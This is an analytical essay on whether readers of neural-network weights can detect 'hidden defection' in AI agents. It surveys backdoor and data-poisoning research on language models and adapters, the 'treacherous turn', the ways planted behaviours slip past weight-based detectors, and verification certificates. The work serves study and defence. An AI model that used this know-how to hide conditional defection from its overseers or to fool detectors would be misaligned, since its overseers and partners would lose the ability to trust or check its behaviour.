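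Faults in trained networks can be hard to find even with a clue. *Weight-Space Programming for Materials Science* (2026) describes networks that had learned to rely on one misleading input out of 51. Language models had to identify that input from the weights, and the study found no case in which they extracted anything a simple statistic had missed.

A stronger model might do better on Crayton's task. In tests by Marasini and colleagues, an earlier version of the same DeepSeek model scored 0.187 for fixing networks, while GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.571, though it attempted only 9 of the 13 tasks. Models are also improving quickly. GPT-6 Astra solved 13 of 30 test cases chosen because it had done poorly on that type of task, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, solved 29.

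A successful repair would not prove that a model had found the fault, though. When Kundu asked Claude to fix a policy that could not land a simulated spacecraft, every attempt rebuilt the network around a well-known landing rule, which did not require discovering the policy's own strategy. Similarly, all four successful repairs under Crayton's original wording changed a single weight and produced a different optimal strategy instead of restoring the original one.

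A prospective partner mainly needs to find the fault, because a hidden defection is a small change to an otherwise good policy. Suppose a reader recognizes 94% of conditional cooperators but misses 13 of every 18 policies with one harmful change, the rate at which DeepSeek failed to locate the fault. With the one-shot payoffs used earlier, defectors would average 3.89 against conditional cooperators, who would average 2.94 against each other, so defectors would do better than conditional cooperators in any mix of the two. This estimate is rough, since noticing that something is wrong may be easier than saying where, but a partner would also lack DeepSeek's information that every network had a fault.

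The partner could instead have the language model recover the state machine and then use ordinary code to search it for defections. This search is quick and exact for a machine with 15 states, but it can only find defections that the language model included in the machine.

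## Finding hidden defection in weights

Hidden defection is much like a problem that security researchers study, the backdoor or Trojan. A backdoor is a behavior that someone builds into a network and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) altered a small share of a language model's training examples to build a backdoor into it. The model's task was to sort harmless prompts from attempts to hijack an AI system. It still sorted about 95% of ordinary prompts correctly, but it called any attack harmless if a particular citation came before it.

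Ordinary tests would not reveal such a backdoor, so many researchers have looked for signs of it in the weights. Their results are the best evidence so far on whether a reader could find a hidden defection.

### Where backdoors and defectors differ

In most backdoor research, the trigger is an odd word, phrase or image patch that honest users would almost never enter, and the attacker has to put it into the input. A defector can instead wait for an ordinary situation, such as a deal large enough to be worth cheating on. Honest agents may also treat large deals differently, perhaps by referring them to their owners, so weights that respond only to large deals are not suspicious in themselves.

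The designer of a counterpart also has more power than the attacker in a typical backdoor experiment, because the designer controls every weight while the attacker alters only some of the training data. Most benchmarks include only backdoors that work nearly every time, but an agent that betrays its partner in half of all large deals may still earn more than an honest one.

A closer match to hidden defection is the "treacherous turn", in which an agent behaves well until misbehaving becomes worthwhile. TrojAI, a US intelligence program, spent several years testing backdoor detectors. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), lists the treacherous turn as a subject for future research, so even the largest effort in this field has not covered the case that matters most for cooperation.

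### What weight-based detectors measure

Some detectors look for an outlier among the rows of weights in a network's last layer, where each output has its own row. If a trigger must push every kind of input toward one output, that output must respond to a wider range of features than the others, so its weights tend to have a larger sum. Reese and colleagues describe a detector that adds up each row and applies Dixon's Q-test, which divides the gap between the outlying sum and its nearest neighbor by the range of all the sums. For sums of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 3.4, the result is 2.2/2.5 = 0.88. The usual cutoff for five values is 0.71, so the last row counts as an outlier.

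This test cannot work for an agent with only two outputs, because neither of two numbers can be an outlier. *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code* (Hussain, Rabin and Alipour, 2024) instead compares the two rows directly in poisoned versions of nine language models. In one task, the trigger made the models label vulnerable code as safe. The weights for "safe" were not shifted relative to those for "vulnerable". There was no clear shift even when only the last layer had been trained, which should have concentrated the change there. Hussain and colleagues suggest that the backdoor is spread over more weights in these models than in the image classifiers studied earlier, and that triggers in code leave a weaker trace in the weights.

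Other detectors use norms, which measure the overall size of a matrix. The most common norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, found that the average norms of clean and backdoored image classifiers overlapped so much that they were no better than guessing for telling the two apart. One might expect a difference because a backdoored network has to react strongly to a small trigger, which could require larger weights. A predictor given a separate norm for each matrix was right 64% of the time, so the norms do contain some information.

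A matrix's spectrum, its set of singular values, is more informative. It describes how strongly the matrix amplifies inputs in different directions, and a backdoor that links one trigger to one response may add a single strong direction. For example, if a matrix has four singular values of 1, the largest accounts for 25% of the total. If a backdoor raises one of them to 3, its share becomes 50%. Reordering the hidden units doesn't change the singular values.

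Huster and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the weights themselves to distinguish clean networks from backdoored ones. From a labeled collection of both, they selected the 1,000 weights that best separated the two groups, and the classifier decided from a weighted sum of these. If the networks all started from one public model, they first subtracted that model's weights to isolate the changes. For networks trained from random starting weights, they sorted the weights in each matrix by size so that the order of the units no longer mattered. Sorting raised the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.87 for a group of digit classifiers trained from scratch. It lowered the AUROC from 1.00 to 0.80 for one group of fine-tuned networks, presumably because the position of each weight was informative there.

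A small example shows what most of these measures leave out. Suppose an agent can cooperate, defect or refer a deal to its owner. Its only hidden unit computes relu(v − 100), where v is the deal's value in whole dollars. The output constants are 1 for "cooperate" and 0 for the other two actions.

| | Factors for "cooperate", "defect" and "refer" | Row sums, sorted | Norm | Singular value | Action above $100 |
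|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Honest agent** | 0, 0, 10 | 0, 0, 10 | 10 | 10 | Refers the deal to its owner |
| **Defector** | 0, 10, 0 | 0, 0, 10 | 10 | 10 | Defects |

Both agents cooperate on every deal up to $100. A detector based on norms, singular values or sorted weights gets the same numbers for both, so it must accept both or reject both. To tell them apart, a reader has to work out which action the unusual weights lead to.

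### Results from the TrojAI program

TrojAI was organized as a series of competitions. In each round, research teams received labeled networks, built a detector and submitted it to a server that tested it on networks they had not seen. Two weight-based methods took part in several of the same rounds, one using summary statistics and the other the linear classifier. The table gives their AUROCs, along with the best score among the linear classifier's competitors:

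| Round | Task of the networks | Weight statistics | Linear classifier | Best competitor of the linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Finding objects in images | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Choosing actions | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Answering questions | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16 | Choosing actions | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

Rounds 14 and 16 are the most relevant to cooperation because their networks are policies. Both methods did well on them, but the teams had more than 200 labeled policies to learn from in each. Huster and colleagues estimate that their method generally needs about 50 labeled networks. Someone deciding whether to cooperate would rarely have 50 versions of the counterpart's network with half of them known to be defectors.

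In round 13, the linear classifier did little better than chance on test networks that differed from the training networks and had different triggers. The winning entry reconstructed possible triggers, which requires running the network. Changing the trigger doesn't always hurt detection this much. In a separate experiment with small networks that classify clothing, Huster and colleagues trained their detector on one type of trigger and tested it on another, and its AUROC was between 0.83 and 1.00 when they sorted the weights.

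Reese and colleagues also report that for a fixed task and type of trigger, detection accuracy fell as network size increased. A large network with a simple task has many weights that the task doesn't need, and the effects of a backdoor can blend in among them. Huster and colleagues suggest avoiding networks with much more capacity than their task requires, and a prospective partner could ask for the same. By the end of the program, Reese and colleagues considered detection in large language models an unsolved problem.

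Another TrojAI experiment is relevant to agents that defect only some of the time. Four detectors had perfect scores on language models whose backdoors worked more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators tried the detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the results varied widely, and the worst was close to random guessing. In an earlier round with smaller question-answering models, weaker backdoors had lowered the median AUROC by less than 0.05. Detectors that do well on reliable backdoors therefore may or may not do well on weaker ones.

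Detectors also make errors on networks without planted triggers. A classifier may learn to associate cows with grass, for example, and this shortcut can act like a trigger. Reese and colleagues call such shortcuts "natural Trojans" and found that they often led to false alarms.

### Perfect scores on adapters

Many developers now share adapters instead of whole models. An adapter is a small set of changes to the weights of a public model, and the most common kind is LoRA. Adapters make hidden defection easier to detect because anyone can see exactly what the developer changed.

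In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) summarized each adapter in 20 numbers. They calculated five statistics for each of four matrices from one layer: the largest singular value, its share of the total, how evenly the singular values are spread, the norm, and how extreme the individual weights are. For each of three families of language models, they trained a detector on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters and tested it on 50 more of each. All three detectors classified every test adapter correctly.

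A perfect score on 50 backdoored adapters is still consistent with a true miss rate of almost 6%, which is too high when betrayal is very harmful. The test was also fairly easy, because the training and test adapters had the same two types of trigger. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume that the attacker does not adapt to the detector, but a counterpart's designer would.

Lelle tested a statistic that measures how much the size of the changes varies across the parts of an adapter. It separated clean from backdoored adapters perfectly on a model with 1.5 billion weights, but its AUROC fell to 0.65 on a model with 7 billion weights from the same family, where no similar statistic exceeded 0.70. In the larger model, the random starting point of training affected the weights more than the number of poisoned examples did. On a small model from another family, this statistic scored 0.56,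 while several other statistics separated the adapters perfectly.

Cutoffs did not transfer between adapter sizes either. When Lelle applied the cutoff for one size to others, it missed every backdoor in smaller adapters and flagged every clean adapter among the larger ones. An adapter's size is public, so a user could look up the right cutoff. But someone would first have to build labeled adapters for the base model to find out which statistic works.

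*Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) examines attacks that are new to a detector. According to Kabra and colleagues, it showed that good scores on familiar attacks do not carry over to unseen ones. One problem, according to *Z-PEFT*, is that summarizing a whole matrix with a few spectral statistics discards local signs of tampering. Its detector therefore keeps separate information about each attention head, one of the parallel units within a language model's layers. The detector separates clean and backdoored adapters almost perfectly when the attacks are familiar, and it generalizes well to new ones.

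### Learning from harmless oddities

Most of the detectors described so far learn from examples of backdoors, but Kabra and colleagues used none. They taught a language model to simulate tiny transformers, then trained another copy, which they call a Weight Oracle, to answer questions about the weights of transformers of the same size.

The model's training set contained about 4,400 transformers. Some were normal, and others had a deliberate but harmless oddity, such as dead units, enlarged weights, or a tendency to favor one output whenever a certain symbol appeared. The last of these is the closest to a backdoor, but none of the transformers contained an actual one. The model learned to answer 17 fixed questions, such as whether the weights suggest a shortcut that bypasses normal processing. To examine a new transformer, Kabra and colleagues asked the model 13 of these questions and combined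 the answers into one suspicion score.

They then tested it on 50 clean and 50 backdoored transformers. With a standard backdoor, the AUROC was 0.93, and at one cutoff the model detected 94% of the backdoored networks while flagging 20% of the clean ones. If hidden defectors were as easy to find as these backdoors, a partner using this cutoff would have a = 0.80 and m = 0.06, the values used in the earlier break-even calculation.

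On a mixture of four kinds of backdoor, the AUROC fell to 0.81. Kabra and colleagues compared the model with a hand-made statistic based on the part of the network that standard backdoors use:

| Kind of backdoor | Hand-made statistic | Weight Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Made to look normal to hand-made detectors | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Uses a different route through the network | 0.52 | 0.74 |
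| Much weaker than the standard one | 0.45 | 0.77 |

The hand-made statistic is slightly better than the Weight Oracle on the standard backdoor, but no better than chance on two of the others. The Weight Oracle is more consistent, and consistency matters more to a partner because a dishonest designer can choose which kind of backdoor to use.

A consistent detector can still be inadequate if its lowest score is too low. AUROC alone does not determine the miss rate at a given cutoff, but we can estimate it roughly if the scores of clean and backdoored networks both follow bell curves of equal width. In that case, a detector with an AUROC of 0.74 and 20% false alarms misses about 47% of backdoors. That is above the break-even limit of 44% found earlier, so a designer who used only this kind of backdoor would make the detector useless for cooperation. For the weak backdoors, the same estimate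 gives a miss rate of about 41%.

The backdoor in the second row was designed to look normal to the hand-made detectors, and it lowered the hand-made statistic's score from 0.93 to 0.80. The Weight Oracle's score fell less, from 0.89 to 0.82, but the backdoor was not designed to fool it. The experiment therefore does not show how well the Weight Oracle would do against a designer who could query it while building a network.

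The detector's mistakes suggest that it responds to side effects of backdoors and not to the backdoors themselves. A backdoor barely changed one transformer's weights, and that transformer scored −56.5, slightly cleaner than the −55.5 of a typical clean one. Kabra and colleagues acknowledge that the detector seems to have learned a rule of thumb about one route through the network instead of a general concept of a backdoor.

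Kabra and colleagues tested whether learning to simulate a network helps a model find the network's backdoors, by starting the training from the version that had learned simulation. Across the whole mixture of backdoors, the AUROC was 0.73, compared with 0.81 without the simulation training. It rose to 0.97 on standard backdoors but fell to 0.57 on those that use a different route and to 0.50 on weak ones. The questions concern the size and pattern of the weights, so answering them does not require simulation, and the earlier training apparently led the model to look in the wrong places.

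All of these transformers were tiny, and every trigger was a single symbol. A defector that responds to the value of a deal or the course of a negotiation would have a more complicated trigger than any in this test.

### Picking out the poisoned model

Goworek and colleagues tried larger networks and a reader with no special training. They gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of language models as text, without letting it run code, and asked it to pick the bad one from each pair. The first two tests used complete models with 190 million weights, and the bad model had been poisoned to produce gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared. The other tests used pairs of adapters for a model with 800 million weights.

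| What Astra had to pick out | Correct answers | Probability of doing at least as well by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| A model poisoned throughout its training | 10 of 10 | 0.1% |
| A model poisoned by extra training at the end | 7 of 10 | 17% |
| An adapter that makes the model lie or run a scam | 23 of 32 | 1% |
| An adapter with a backdoor, at high effort | 13 of 32 | 89% |
| An adapter with a backdoor, at extra-high effort | 17 of 32 | 43% |

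These probabilities are calculated as if each answer were a separate test, but Astra saw the same few models repeatedly. The first row, for example, covers a single pair. Even the best results are therefore weak evidence of how Astra would do on other models.

The perfect score also depended on an accident of the design. Goworek and colleagues had trained the two models separately, so their weights differed much more than those of the second pair, where one model was made by training the other a little further. In every run, Astra found that a few special symbols that are rare in normal text had trained weights in the poisoned model but seemingly untrained ones in the clean model, and it concluded that these symbols were the trigger. The trained weights were probably traces of the gibberish, which drew on the model's entire vocabulary. An agent that defects through an ordinary action would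 leave no such trace.

In the second pair, Astra usually concluded, wrongly, that the poisoned model had learned to stop writing too early. It never identified the keyword in either pair. In the 64 attempts with backdoored adapters, it identified neither the keyword nor what the backdoor did, which was to insert malicious links or refuse to help.

The adapter results are particularly discouraging for cooperation. Astra did better than chance on adapters that always make a model lie or run a scam, but a partner could discover that by talking to the model. Astra did no better than chance when the bad behavior was hidden behind a trigger, which is when reading the weights would have been most valuable.

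As in the sycophancy tests, Astra had to choose between two models, which is easier than judging one. But it had to work without code, and Goworek and colleagues expect that programming tools could help.

### Attackers who can set the weights

*Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers* (Shor, Fetaya and colleagues, 2025) reports that classifiers that read weights are harder to fool than ordinary image classifiers, even without special training. This seems encouraging for detecting deliberate deception, but the attacker in the study was much more restricted than the designer of a counterpart would be.

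In the system Shor and colleagues studied, each image is converted into a small network that gives the brightness at any position in the image. A classifier then takes the weights specific to that image as input and identifies the object. The attacker tries to cause a wrong answer by making small changes to the image before the conversion. Shor and colleagues mostly used gradient-based attacks, which calculate how each small change to the image would affect the classifier's output.

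The classifier correctly labeled about 89% of unaltered clothing images. With the largest changes allowed, the best gradient attack lowered its accuracy to 34%, and a standard set of attacks that does not rely only on gradients lowered it to 5%. Shor and colleagues attribute the difference to the conversion step, which removes much of the fine disturbance from the image and makes the gradients hard to use. The classifier's apparent robustness thus comes largely from this step, which some attacks can get around.

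Shor and colleagues did not let the attacker set the weights directly, partly because it is hard to define what counts as a small change to a network's weights. One of their attacks searched among weights instead of images, but the result still had to correspond to a nearly unchanged image and go through the conversion again.

The designer of a counterpart faces no such obstacle. The reader receives the weights exactly as the designer left them, and the designer can make large changes as long as the agent still does what the designer wants. The study therefore gives no evidence that a reader of policies would still work against a dishonest designer.

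A partner could add a similar step by training a fresh network to imitate the counterpart and reading the imitation's weights instead. This might remove patterns that the designer planted to mislead the partner. But the original network would still be the one that acts, and the imitation would probably miss a defection that almost never occurs.

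## What no reader can guarantee, and agents built to be read

Results from complexity theory and cryptography make it very unlikely that any reader can quickly find every hidden defection in every network. But those results concern networks that designers may build however they like. A designer who wants others to cooperate with an agent can choose to build one that is easy to check.

### Checking every input

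Suppose a partner wants to know whether an agent defects on any input within stated limits. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that questions of this kind are NP-complete for networks with relu units. A proposed input is easy to check by running the network on it, but nobody knows a method of finding an input that makes the agent defect that is fast for every network. Such a method would also solve thousands of other problems for which no fast method is known.

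Their proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is a list of conditions, each naming three yes-or-no statements (or their opposites), at least one of which must be true. If q1, q2 and q3 are 1 for true and 0 for false, one relu unit is enough to test a condition:

1 − relu(1 − q1 − q2 − q3)

Suppose a puzzle has a list of conditions, each met if at least one of its statements is true. An agent's network can compute 1 for each condition that is met and 0 for each that is not, then add the results to count the conditions met. If the agent defects only when all the conditions are met, it has a hidden defection exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A reader that could always find the defection quickly could therefore also solve the puzzle quickly.

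The difficulty comes from the relu units, each of which is either on, passing its value along, or off, giving zero. Once we know which units are on, only linear equations and inequalities remain, and standard software solves those quickly. But the number of on-off combinations doubles with each added unit, so 300 units have about 2 × 10^90. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains that, in the worst case, a solver has to check them all.

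In practice, many combinations of on and off units are impossible. Katz and colleagues' program calculates limits on each unit's value, and these often show that the unit is always on or always off. They used it to prove properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU units each. Earlier specialized tools could handle only 10 to 20 hidden units. According to the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), the number of cases still grows exponentially in the worst case.

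In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted a stronger assumption about 3-SAT, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It held that every 3-SAT algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) time for n variables, where c is some fixed number above zero. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n. Verification remains NP-complete, because Katz and colleagues' result did not depend on the hypothesis. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) points out that OpenAI's algorithm does not apply to NP problems in general, because translating them into 3-SAT can add too many variables. The algorithm does not help with 3-SAT in practice either. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is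 more than any computer could store.

### Defections that no efficient reader can find

NP-completeness means only that some networks are hard to check. A result from cryptography is more worrying because it concerns deliberate tampering. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can give some kinds of network a hidden behavior that no efficient algorithm can detect, even with the full weights and training data.

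The theorem covers only two simple training methods, one of which produces relu networks with a single hidden layer. Goldwasser and colleagues leave other popular methods as an open question. "Undetectable" means no efficient algorithm can tell the tampered network from one trained by the same method without tampering. "Efficient" means the algorithm's running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size.

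For the networks it covers, the theorem rules out conditional cooperation based on weights alone. A reader must accept tampered and honest networks equally often, so the miss rate m equals the recognition rate a. With the payoffs used earlier (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), a defector then averages 1 + 4a against a conditional cooperator, while two conditional cooperators average 1 + 3a − a² against each other. The defector does better for every a above zero. At least for these networks, a similar negative result to the one Duclaux and colleagues found for black-box testing therefore holds for readers with full access.

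Each training method needs its own assumption. For ReLU networks, the assumption is that it is hard to find a planted clique, a group of mutually connected points hidden in a large random graph. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis removed one argument that finding cliques is hard in the worst case, but the theorem depends on a different claim, that finding them is hard in random graphs.

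The other method relies on lattice problems being hard to solve. These problems involve regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November 2026, Anthropic published a new quantum algorithm for some of them. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, explains that the attack exploits the algebraic structure of certain lattices. Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the case for relying on them. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, adds that the algorithm appears impractical even on a large quantum computer. Goldwasser and colleagues state their assumption for lattice problems in general, not only structured ones, so the new attack does not appear to undermine their theorem.

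### Asking the counterpart for proof

A partner can cooperate only with agents it can verify and defect against the rest, so it does not have to read every network it meets. The counterpart's designer is then responsible for making verification possible. Critch and colleagues proved that no counterpart can exploit an agent that cooperates only if it finds a proof that the counterpart will cooperate. They note that such agents give others an incentive to be legible, or easy to read.

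Under this rule, no defector passes if the proofs are sound, so m is zero in the break-even calculation. A conditional cooperator and a defector then each earn 1 when they meet. With S = 0, two conditional cooperators average 1 + 3a − a², which is more than 1 as long as some honest agents pass. Conditional cooperators therefore do better than defectors even when conditional cooperators are rare.

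Published proofs have the same benefit as shared readings. If both agents cooperate only when both proofs are valid, two conditional cooperators average a payoff of 1 + 2a², however low S is.

The simplest way to make an agent easier to verify is to keep its network small, or to set most of its weights to zero so that each unit depends on only a few others. A designer can also choose an architecture that is easier to verify. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe "two-level lattice" networks, for which specialized fast algorithms exist.

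The same function can be easy or hard to verify depending on how the designer writes it. One tool in the competition, Relusplitter, rewrites a network to compute the same outputs with more units that can be either on or off. A basic verifier settled only 43% of a set of tasks that included these networks, though the two best tools settled every task in the set. A designer who wants an agent to be read can instead try to build it with units that stay on or stay off over the inputs that matter.

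A designer can go further by compiling the network from a program and publishing both the program and the compiler. The partner then reruns the compiler and checks that the weights match. Comparing files fails for trained networks, but it works here because the partner can read the program instead of the weights. Crayton's compiled strategies suit this approach, and networks that GPT-6 Astra wrote were orderly enough for language models to translate back into exact programs.

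### A certificate for a two-unit network

A designer can also supply a certificate, a proof that the network has a stated property, in a form that takes little compute to check. One common kind uses interval bounds. The checker gives the network a range for each input rather than a single value, and calculates a range for each unit that is certain to contain every value the unit could take.

Suppose an agent observes two numbers between 0 and 1. The first, c, is the share of past deals in which the counterpart cooperated, and the second, v, is the value of the current deal as a fraction of the largest one allowed. The agent has two hidden units:

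h1 = relu(c + v)

h2 = relu(v − 0.5)

The score for cooperating is h1, the score for defecting is 2 · h2, and the agent takes the action with the higher score. The designer wants to prove that the agent cooperates with anyone whose record c is at least 0.6, on deals of any size. This holds if h1 − 2 · h2 is above zero for all such records and deal sizes.

To find the lowest possible difference, the checker takes the lowest value of h1 and subtracts twice the highest value of h2:

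| Deals covered | Range of h1 | Range of h2 | Lower bound on h1 − 2 · h2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, v from 0 to 1 | 0.6 to 2 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 |
| Small, v from 0 to 0.5 | 0.6 to 1.5 | 0 | 0.6 − 0 = 0.6 |
| Large, v from 0.5 to 1 | 1.1 to 2 | 0 to 0.5 | 1.1 − 1 = 0.1 |

The first row proves nothing, because its bound is below zero. That bound combines the lowest h1, at v = 0, with the highest h2, at v = 1, and no single deal has both values. Splitting the deals at v = 0.5, where h2 switches on, gives two rows that together cover every deal, and both of their bounds are above zero. The bounds are cautious, since the true minimum is 0.6, but they are sufficient.

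The certificate consists of the last two rows and the instruction to split at v = 0.5. A partner can check it with a few additions, without searching for the split or trusting the designer. If the designer changed the 2 in the defection score to a 4, the agent would defect at c = 0.6 and v = 1, where defection would score 2 and cooperation 1.6. The claim would then be false, so no way of splitting the deals would yield a valid certificate.

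Certificates also avoid the undetectability theorem, which concerns what a reader can learn from the weights and training data. A tampered network may look exactly like an honest one, but if it defects on some inputs, nobody can supply a valid proof that it never defects on them. But if an honest training method has undetectable backdoors, no efficient algorithm can certify its networks from their weights alone. An honest designer would then need extra information for the proof, or a different training method.

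Only one of the two units needed a split here. If many units need splits, a certificate may have so many cases that even checking it takes a lot of computation.

### What verifiers can handle

An annual competition tests how well current software does this. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that 8 teams took part in 2025, on 25 sets of tasks. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 sets. The best tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck came second. Its developers made it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, so developing a verifier may no longer be very expensive.

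These are the results for some of the sets:

| What the tools had to check | Weights | Inputs | Settled by the best tool | Settled by the third-best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 | 9 of 80 |
| Safety of control systems in every state | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 | 186 of 186 |
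| Databases and video streaming | 33,000 to 37 million | 1 to 308 | 194 of 194 | 163 of 194 |
| Recognition of 100 kinds of object | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 | 137 of 200 |

The collision-avoidance networks are the ones Katz and colleagues studied. Some of the original checks took days or never finished, but three tools now complete all of them within a limit of about two minutes. Size doesn't reliably predict difficulty, because the drone controller has the fewest weights and almost every tool failed on it. The largest network in the competition, an image classifier with 138 million weights, is also an easier test than its size suggests, because some of its tasks allow only a single pixel to change.

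Most tasks with large networks concern small changes to one example. Cooperation requires proof about every situation the agent might meet. The tasks in the second row of the table require this kind of proof, and their networks have at most about 4,000 weights. Crayton's networks have only 1,218 weights, but they also have memory, so a proof about ten rounds would have to follow 32 hidden units through each round, or 320 in all.

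Language models are much further from being verifiable. The competition's small vision transformers have only 68,000 to 76,000 weights, and their designers simplified them to make verification easier.

Verifiers also make mistakes, so the miss rate is not quite zero in practice. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. One of them, Agate, gave 955, partly because a bug spoiled its counterexamples. The organizers usually do not know the right answer in advance, so they may catch a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a certificate should leave a margin above zero.

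A certificate that a short, simple program can check would reduce the need to trust a complicated verifier. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring such certificates as a longer-term goal for the competition, so agents cannot yet expect every verifier to produce one.

### Cleaning a network or supervising its training

A partner that cannot verify a network might ask to train it a little further before play, which could disrupt a hidden defection without anyone having to find it. Goldwasser and colleagues show that this is unreliable, because one of their backdoors survives such training. That backdoor is undetectable only to black-box testing, and they leave open whether backdoors that are undetectable from the weights can also survive. Further training could also damage an honest agent's cooperative behavior.

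Another option is to add random noise to the agent's inputs, so that a precisely chosen trigger no longer works. The partner then needs to know how much a trigger can change an input. A designer who knows the amount of noise can choose a trigger that withstands it, and adding more noise in response may make the agent useless. Noise also does little against an agent that defects on every large deal, since a slightly altered large deal is still large.

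The parties could instead agree on the training data and procedure, and the designer could prove to the partner that the training followed them. The partner would also have to supply the random numbers, or verify how the designer chose them, because a designer can plant backdoors that are undetectable from the weights by tampering with these numbers alone. Producing the proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself. The proof shows only that the designer followed the agreed procedure, which may still produce an agent that defects.

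### The price of being readable

Training a network to be verifiable can make it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report results for image classifiers trained to allow proofs. When the proofs had to cover changes of up to 2/255 of each pixel's full range, one network classified 83.5% of images correctly, and the verifier α,β-CROWN could certify 66.0%. When they had to cover changes of up to 8/255, a network of the same design classified 57.2% correctly, with proofs for 35.5%.

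Widening the network did not solve the problem. At 2/255, it raised accuracy slightly, to 85.4%, but lowered the share of images with proofs to 60.3%. The verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of images, up from 6.6%, even with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

If the attempt to prove that an honest agent cooperates runs out of time, a strict partner will treat the agent as a defector. Faster verifiers would reduce these losses but probably not eliminate them. If every cooperative network had a short proof of its cooperation, NP would equal co-NP, and complexity theorists believe these two classes of problem are different. With published proofs, two honest agents average a payoff of only 1.18 each if 30% of honest agents can prove that they cooperate, compared with 2.28 if 80% can.

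Whether a designer should make an agent verifiable depends on how many others do. Suppose verifiable agents always recognize each other, and the capability an agent loses by being verifiable lowers its payoff by k per encounter. Before subtracting k, the agent earns 3 instead of 1 whenever it meets another verifiable agent, a gain of 2. Verifiability is worthwhile if the share of verifiable agents is above k/2. With k = 0.5, more than a quarter of the population must already be verifiable, so the first designers to try it would lose unless they acted together.

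Specifying exactly what the proof should establish is also difficult. The competition's tools check numerical conditions on a network's inputs and outputs, such as "if c is at least 0.6, the score for cooperating is higher". Since 2026, the format for these conditions has been able to describe several networks at once, which is useful for claims about how two agents respond to each other. But "negotiates in good faith" is hard to express in this form. An agent could also meet a condition while evading its purpose, since the certificate above would still be valid if the agent defected against everyone with a record of 0.59. The partner should therefore choose the property to be proved, or at least agree to it.

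The competition task closest to negotiation shows how verification might work for an agent that uses language. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network of about 4,000 weights sorts the lists into two classes. The tools try to prove that the small network correctly classifies every list within a range that covers many rewordings of a sentence. The network's designers suggest using verified networks like this one as filters for larger systems.

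An agent could similarly use a large network to understand a deal and a small, verified one to decide whether to cooperate. This would preserve most of the agent's capability, but the certificate would cover only the small network. The large one could still cause a defection by describing an honest partner as a cheat.

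## Comparison with black-box testing and with reading activations

A partner that cannot get a proof that an agent will cooperate, or gets one that covers only part of the agent, can use evidence instead. It can run the agent many times and count defections, or use the weights to calculate how often the agent would defect. It can also examine the agent's activations during a run for anything that the outputs don't reveal.

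### What clean tests prove

Suppose the counterpart defects in a fraction p of the situations it will meet, and a partner tests it in n situations drawn at random from the same mix. The probability that all n tests come out clean is (1 − p)^n. With 95% confidence, the partner can rule out any p that makes this probability less than 0.05. The borderline value satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, or n · ln(1 − p) ≈ −3.

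When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper limit on p after n clean tests is about 3/n. After 300 clean tests, the defection rate is probably below 1%. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes about three million clean tests. A partner that runs 3,000 tests has a 0.3% chance of setting off a one-in-a-million trigger.

Whether this matters depends on the cost of being betrayed. With the usual payoffs (R = 3, P = 1), cooperating with an agent that defects at rate p earns 3(1 − p) + Sp, which is more than mutual defection as long as p is below 2/(3 − S):

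| Sucker payoff S | Highest acceptable defection rate | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 3 |
| −100 | 1.9% | 153 |
| −10,000 | 0.02% | About 15,000 |
| −1,000,000 | 0.0002% | About 1.5 million |

By these numbers, testing looks better than the weight readers described so far. At S = −100, the reader in the break-even calculation could not make conditional cooperation worthwhile, but 153 tests without a defection are enough. A designer can't gain much by choosing the defection rate carefully. The rate that hurts the partner most is about 2.6%, and an agent with that rate passes all 153 tests less than 2% of the time. On average, it leaves the partner only about 0.01 worse off than mutual defection.

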